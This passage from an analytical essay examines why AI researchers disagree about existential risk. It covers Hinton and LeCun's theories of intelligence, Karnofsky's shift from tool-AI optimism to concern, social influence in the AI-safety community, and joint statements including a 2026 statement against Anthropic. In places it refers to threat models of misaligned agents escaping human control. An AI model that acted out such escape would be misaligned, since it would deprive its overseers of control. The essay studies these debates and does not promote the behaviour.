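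Two doctoral students checked the premises that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the chains with the summaries, which language models had also written, so they would not have caught errors in summarising the interviews. They also did not check how the models later sorted disagreements into types, and some of those labels are debatable. For example, the models classified the dispute over countermeasures as factual, although nobody has any facts about how countermeasures work against a superintelligence.

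The study may also understate disagreements about values. Almost everyone opposes extinction, but people could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who has to prove their case, and speakers seldom state their views on these questions. The researchers also acknowledge that their categories do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues thought disputes about what counts as good evidence were central to their eight-week debate.

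Podcast guests are also a selected group, and what they say in public may differ from the reasoning that led them to their views. Koçak, Puranam and Truong make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. A map of LeCun's premises shows which of them would have to be false for him to be wrong, but not whether he believes his conclusion because of them or found them afterwards.

### Employer, temperament or theory of intelligence

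Hinton and LeCun both helped to invent the technology and both knew the arguments about existential risk, but they drew opposite conclusions. Their case rules out the simple explanation that researchers disagree only because some don't understand neural networks or haven't heard the arguments. Expertise and exposure to the arguments could still shift researchers' views on average.

Employment explains little of the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. Hinton became alarmed while working at Google. LeCun was unworried during his time at Meta and remains so after leaving. His new company, AMI Labs, gives him a commercial reason to say that language models are inadequate, but he was already saying so in 2018. Among Fridman's guests, people from industry were less likely than the others to be pessimistic about AI, though optimists may be more inclined to take jobs in industry.

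Temperament is a somewhat better explanation for their disagreement. Hinton was gloomy about what governments would do with AI long before he feared losing control of it, while LeCun expects people to solve engineering problems as they arise. A gloomy person may need less evidence to become alarmed. But Hinton was just as gloomy in 2015, so his temperament can't explain why he changed his mind in 2023.

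Their theories of intelligence explain the timing best. In 2018 Hinton told Ford that a child wandering around is always trying to predict what happens next, and he gave predicting the next word of a text as another example of the same kind of learning. On that view, a language model that gets very good at predicting words is progress towards general intelligence. LeCun thought then that language was a by-product of intelligence, so for him a fluent model shows that machines have mastered language and little else. Both men interpreted ChatGPT in line with views they had already stated publicly.

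Bengio's change of mind complicates this explanation. Like LeCun, he believed neural networks lacked an essential ingredient of human thought, but he gave up that belief when GPT-4 seemed to reason without that ingredient. A theory of intelligence can therefore delay a change of mind without preventing it.

Comparing Hinton and LeCun cannot show which explanation is right. They differ in their theories, temperaments, ages and career stages, and any of these differences could explain why one is concerned and the other sceptical. Both are also famous partly for disagreeing, which makes them a poor sample of researchers in general. A better test would be to ask several hundred researchers what they think intelligence requires, wait for a system that does something many of them had ruled out, and then check who had changed their mind about the risk.

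LeCun's own work may provide a smaller test. If AMI Labs or anyone else builds a machine that learns how the physical world works by watching it, he will lose his main reason for expecting AGI to be far off. If he is still unworried then, his scepticism must rest more on his confidence in guardrails than on his doubts about language models.

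## Social influence towards concern

Friends, funders and prestige may have made some researchers concerned, just as fear of ridicule may have kept others sceptical. Holden Karnofsky is a useful case because he changed his mind years before ChatGPT and described his views in detail both before and after the change. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with donors' money, and later ran Open Philanthropy, which became a large funder of work on AI safety. He is not a machine-learning researcher, but a change in his views could lead to funding for other people's research.

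### What Karnofsky rejected in 2012

In 2007 Karnofsky met people who introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He never thought the subject absurd. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think donating to the Institute was a good use of money.

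Two years later Karnofsky explained why in a post on the forum LessWrong. One of his objections was more pessimistic than the Institute's own view. The Institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AGI, with goals compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for such a design and found it sound. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the system on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

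Karnofsky thought developers could avoid this danger by building tools instead of agents. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive. The programmer chooses whether the software reports the answer or acts on it. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected AGI to work that way too, and he complained that the Institute had never explained why it would not.

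He also thought the Institute's scenario depended on AGI arriving in a sudden jump. If it came gradually, weaker AI systems would first change the world so much that theories written in 2012 would be useless. In terms of the two arguments for existential risk, Karnofsky already accepted that a very powerful agent would probably be misaligned, but he doubted that anyone needed to build one.

Other complaints were about the Institute itself. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It had few achievements, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed its arguments. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that each complaint was either correct or one the Institute had not answered clearly in writing.

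### Reinterpreting the experts' silence

By early 2015, Karnofsky had come to see misaligned AI as a real risk. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016), he attributed the change mostly to a new explanation for why so few experts endorsed the Institute's arguments.

In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has experts, and that these experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or avoided it "for fear of appearing unserious to others", without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss it.

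Experts' silence can change a person's estimate considerably without any new argument about AI. Suppose the arguments alone would lead someone to give a 20% probability to the claim that AI poses an existential risk. They also think that experts would stay silent 90% of the time if the claim were false, because they would see no need to discuss it, but only 30% of the time if it were true. The silence then divides the odds by three, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 12, and the probability falls to about 8%. If the person later learns that the experts never looked into the matter, silence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it is no longer evidence and the probability returns to 20%.

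The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 influenced Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought its message very similar to what the Institute had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

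A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad. He relied more on reports of what people had said at the conference.

This is an unusual case of informational influence, because Karnofsky was learning to defer *less* to the field's apparent consensus. He put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents partly because he saw no AI researcher using it against Bostrom. But Oren Etzioni was making much the same objection at about the same time, when he complained that people confused intelligence with autonomy, and Field later found a cluster of beliefs among experts that treated AI as a controllable tool. This weakens Karnofsky's inference, since his friends may have been an unrepresentative sample of the field, or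 he may not have come across its better-informed sceptics.

He also had a technical reason to revise the distinction. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His idea of a safe tool had relied on people being able to inspect its reasoning, but deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. Later developments support this reason, since AI companies now sell agents that act on their own for hours.

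### A better opinion of the community

Karnofsky also came to trust the people who had introduced him to the subject. In 2007 he had found them interesting but unaccomplished, and he thought their arguments were thin for such unusual conclusions. Friends he tried the arguments on said they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He thought many of the arguments relied on the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of preventing extinction justified a donation.

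Meeting more of them corrected that impression. Staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally expected to have to give positive reasons for claiming probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. Some had thought about practical and empirical questions as well as philosophical ones. Karnofsky wrote that as his opinion of the effective altruism community improved, he became more inclined to believe its arguments were carefully reasoned.

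This reasoning risks counting the same evidence twice. One of his main reasons for thinking better of the community is that it recognised the danger of AI early, and he then takes the danger more seriously because he thinks better of the community. If each belief supports the other, modest evidence can produce a lot of confidence. But he also had other reasons to respect the community. For instance, Open Philanthropy's own investigations had led it to some of the same causes, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics.

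He enjoyed these people's blogs from the start and found their way of talking natural, but he remained sceptical for about seven years, so liking them does not explain when he changed his mind. He suspected the attraction was a weakness and tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. Liking them may have kept him reading and talking until better evidence arrived, without causing the belief itself.

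### Housemates and a $30 million grant

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether a new social circle had influenced him. He thought it had, but called it a "relatively minor" factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and told him about other people's views. He described his other housemates as sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it.

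Six months after Karnofsky published that account, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years. The grant also brought him a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this larger partnership in reply. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, and thought OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if powerful AI came soon.

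The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

These ties matter to anyone judging the grant, but they do not show why Karnofsky believed AI was dangerous. By his own account he had been convinced since early 2015, and the disclosure does not give start dates for the friendships or the relationship. His friends may have influenced his beliefs, he may have made friends among people who already shared them, or the friendships and the beliefs may both have come from working on the same unusual subject in the same city.

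Even complete dates would not show whether the influence was informational or normative. Amodei and Christiano were skilled researchers, so a philanthropist would have had good reason to listen to them even if he had never met them socially. Someone who lives with his technical advisers has reason both to trust them and to want their approval.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organisation generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017 and removed most of its old disclosures, mainly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. That aim is reasonable, but outsiders now have less chance of finding out how often friendship, funding and belief go together.

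### Funding, forums, prizes and students

Karnofsky's case involves one person with unusual power over funding. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how a whole community comes to share such beliefs and keeps them. They use the term *epistemic community* for a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that several overlapping groups, concerned with effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk, have merged into one such community.

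The qualitative study covers four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed says the research team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 the fund gave money to organisations, researchers and media projects in the field. It closed that year when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

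Ahmed and colleagues' central claim is that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A forum post can attract a reader who then applies for a grant, writes more posts and advises newcomers. Much of the community's research appears on forums without formal peer review, and Ahmed says people build on each other's work very quickly because they consider the work urgent. Prizes also direct effort towards the problems their sponsors think important. If a prize rewards the best solution to a presumed danger, few contestants will spend time asking whether the danger is real.

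The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models to try to make them safer. The student encounters arguments, friends and a career together, so even the student might not know which mattered most. Real campus groups combine them too. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where there was cheap pizza and students chatted about their career plans.

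*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by supporters of such outreach, warns that some members of a reading group may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others may notice that they are confused but accept the conclusions anyway. We would expect to see this if concern spread through social influence rather than reasoning. However, the post raises it only as a possibility and does not count how many people do this.

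Ahmed's interviews also suggest that a main reason people join is to discuss these ideas without stigma. Most of the people Ahmed met seemed earnest. Some wore clothing with the movement's logo but said they were not really effective altruists and just liked the community. The ridicule that kept some concerned researchers quiet may therefore have driven others into a group where almost everyone agreed with them.

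Money and recruitment have enlarged the field. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide to expanding it, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of that growth to active recruitment and training. But the number of jobs doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Funding may persuade people that AI is dangerous, let people who already think so work on reducing the risk, or attract people who say they are worried because they want the job.

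Recruitment into safety jobs also cannot account for all the concern in machine learning. Over 600 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and only a small minority of authors at general AI conferences work on safety. The community may still have influenced many of these respondents indirectly, through news coverage or colleagues.

Even Ahmed gives AI capabilities a role. Ahmed says on the podcast that when ChatGPT became popular, sceptical people on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned. Ahmed considers the release a marketing stunt and the field's claims speculative. But if the release changed these people's minds, funding and friendship were not the only causes of their concern.

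Researchers could measure the effect of recruitment by following applicants to an oversubscribed training programme. Those who narrowly get in and those who narrowly miss out should start with similar beliefs. If those who got in were much more worried a year later, the programme would probably be the reason. Researchers would still need to ask further questions to learn whether they had understood the arguments or adopted their friends' opinions.

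### Every young field recruits

Defenders of AI safety can reply that new fields always need money, students, meetings and journals. In the podcast, Ahmed gives the example of John McCarthy, who said he came up with the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. AI turned out to be possible anyway. Ahmed also says that AI safety's funders are using universities, think tanks and the media as those institutions were designed to be used.

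*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott) compares the effective altruism movement's work on AI safety with its work on neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. It finds that in all three areas the movement has ambitions to direct research and change who counts as an expert. Since these ambitions extend to tropical diseases, which are real, the movement's role in spreading concern about AI does not show that the concern is false.

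Social influence affects how much weight the agreement among concerned researchers deserves, because people who have read the same few books and talked to the same few mentors have not judged independently. The weight also depends on who counts as an expert. By 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the question more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He may have been right, but anyone who adopts that view will find that nearly all the leading experts on AI risk are worried about it, because few people devote their careers to a danger they think is imaginary.

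Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that the community is too varied to dismiss as an insular group. Its members come from many countries and disciplines, and some build AI systems and could lose money under strict regulation. This counts against the idea that they all share one financial motive. It is weaker evidence that they formed their views independently. Frazier also notes that many of them joined through effective altruism, which has chapters around the world, so people in different countries can still get their opinions from the same source.

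The best protection against this influence is to let outsiders check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats Ahmed and colleagues' concern that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. Its proposed code of conduct would require researchers to share their materials and document their methods so that people outside the group could challenge their claims. Sceptics inside a university department can be inconvenient, but they also find mistakes that friends miss. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own institutions, the field has avoided some of academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

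### What a joint statement can do

Unlike friends and mentors, who influence people one at a time, a public statement can reach a whole profession in a day. AI researchers had signed such statements before the recent chatbots came out. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), several thousand of them signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in January 2017.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

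Researchers can learn what their colleagues think from a statement like this. Sceptics who had assumed that only outsiders worried about extinction learned that two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for deep learning did too. They could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk somewhat, provided the signatories had not just copied one another.

The statement could also make it easier to agree in public, without changing anybody's beliefs. Suppose ten researchers are privately worried. One will speak up alone, another once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first researcher takes a job that forbids speaking up, all ten stay silent, although the other nine are as worried and as willing to follow as before. A joint statement solves this because the names appear together and nobody has to go first. The organisers had both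 effects in mind. They wrote that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them.

We can tell the two effects apart by comparing what researchers say publicly with what they write in a survey their colleagues will not see. New information should change both, while making it easier to speak should mainly change what they say in public. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' estimates of extinction risk were hardly higher five months after the statement than in 2022, although public discussion of extinction had become far more common. This is better explained by agreement becoming easier to voice than by many researchers privately changing their minds.

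It is only rough evidence, because something else may have reassured researchers while the statement worried them. Language researchers may also have learned little from the statement's list of concerned colleagues, because they already knew in 2022 that their field was divided about AGI.

Its effect probably also depended on the reader. In the eight-week debate, both sides expected to learn more if people they already trusted changed their minds than if their opponents did. Hinton's name would mean more to a machine-learning researcher than to someone who distrusts the whole industry.

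An experiment could separate the effect of signatories' names on researchers' beliefs from their effect on willingness to sign. Researchers who had not seen a statement would be randomly assigned to read it with or without its list of signatories. They would privately estimate the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, then say whether they would sign. If the names made people more willing to sign but left their estimates unchanged, the list would have made it easier to agree publicly without changing beliefs.

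### The signatures of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety released another short text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

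Some signatories have warned about extinction for years, such as Nate Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Others want AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, singles out Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist better known online as Beff Jezos. Other signatories include George Hotz, who founded an AI hardware company, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

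The signatories could agree on the statement because it does not require them to believe that AI might destroy humanity. It only reports that Anthropic warns of losing control. Signatories who believe the warning can condemn the company for ignoring it, while those who think it is exaggerated can condemn the company for using fear to win customers and favourable laws. Both can object to what the statement calls a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

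Organisations can then describe the same signatures in ways that suggest more agreement than there is. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition against Anthropic's safety branding and its pursuit of self-improving AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) puts the danger of self-improving AI first and introduces it with "Experts agree". Some signatories do hold that view, but signing the statement did not commit them to it.

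Such a signature is weak evidence that a researcher is concerned about existential risk. If a researcher is equally likely to be concerned or sceptical, and 60% of concerned researchers and 40% of sceptics would sign a statement when asked, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and a signature raises the probability of concern only from 50% to 60%. If the statement mentions extinction, and 60% of concerned researchers but only 6% of sceptics would sign, a signature raises that probability to about 91%. Signing the 2023 sentence was therefore better evidence of belief. But that sentence did not mention a probability either, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could have signed it in good conscience.

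For a signature to show a change of mind, the signer must also have believed something different before. Soares was already concerned, so his signature doesn't show one. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued, much as LeCun does, that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, so his signature on the 2026 statement might look like a change of mind.

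Pinker could have signed without changing any of those views. A person who thinks extinction fears are mistaken has good reason to dislike a company that promotes them and profits from a reputation for safety. He may also have become worried about self-improving AI, or about one company having so much power. His signature is consistent with any of these explanations. Verdon signed the same words, and hardly anyone would conclude that he had become afraid of AI. The same caution applies to Pinker, unless his own statements show that his view of extinction risk has changed.

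A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance might refuse to sign because they think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, or because they work there. Most people give up little by signing, since the website requires only a name and an email address, and those who run competing AI companies may even benefit. An Anthropic employee could lose their job for signing, so their signature would be better evidence of sincere disapproval, but it would still be a judgement about the company rather than an estimate of existential risk.
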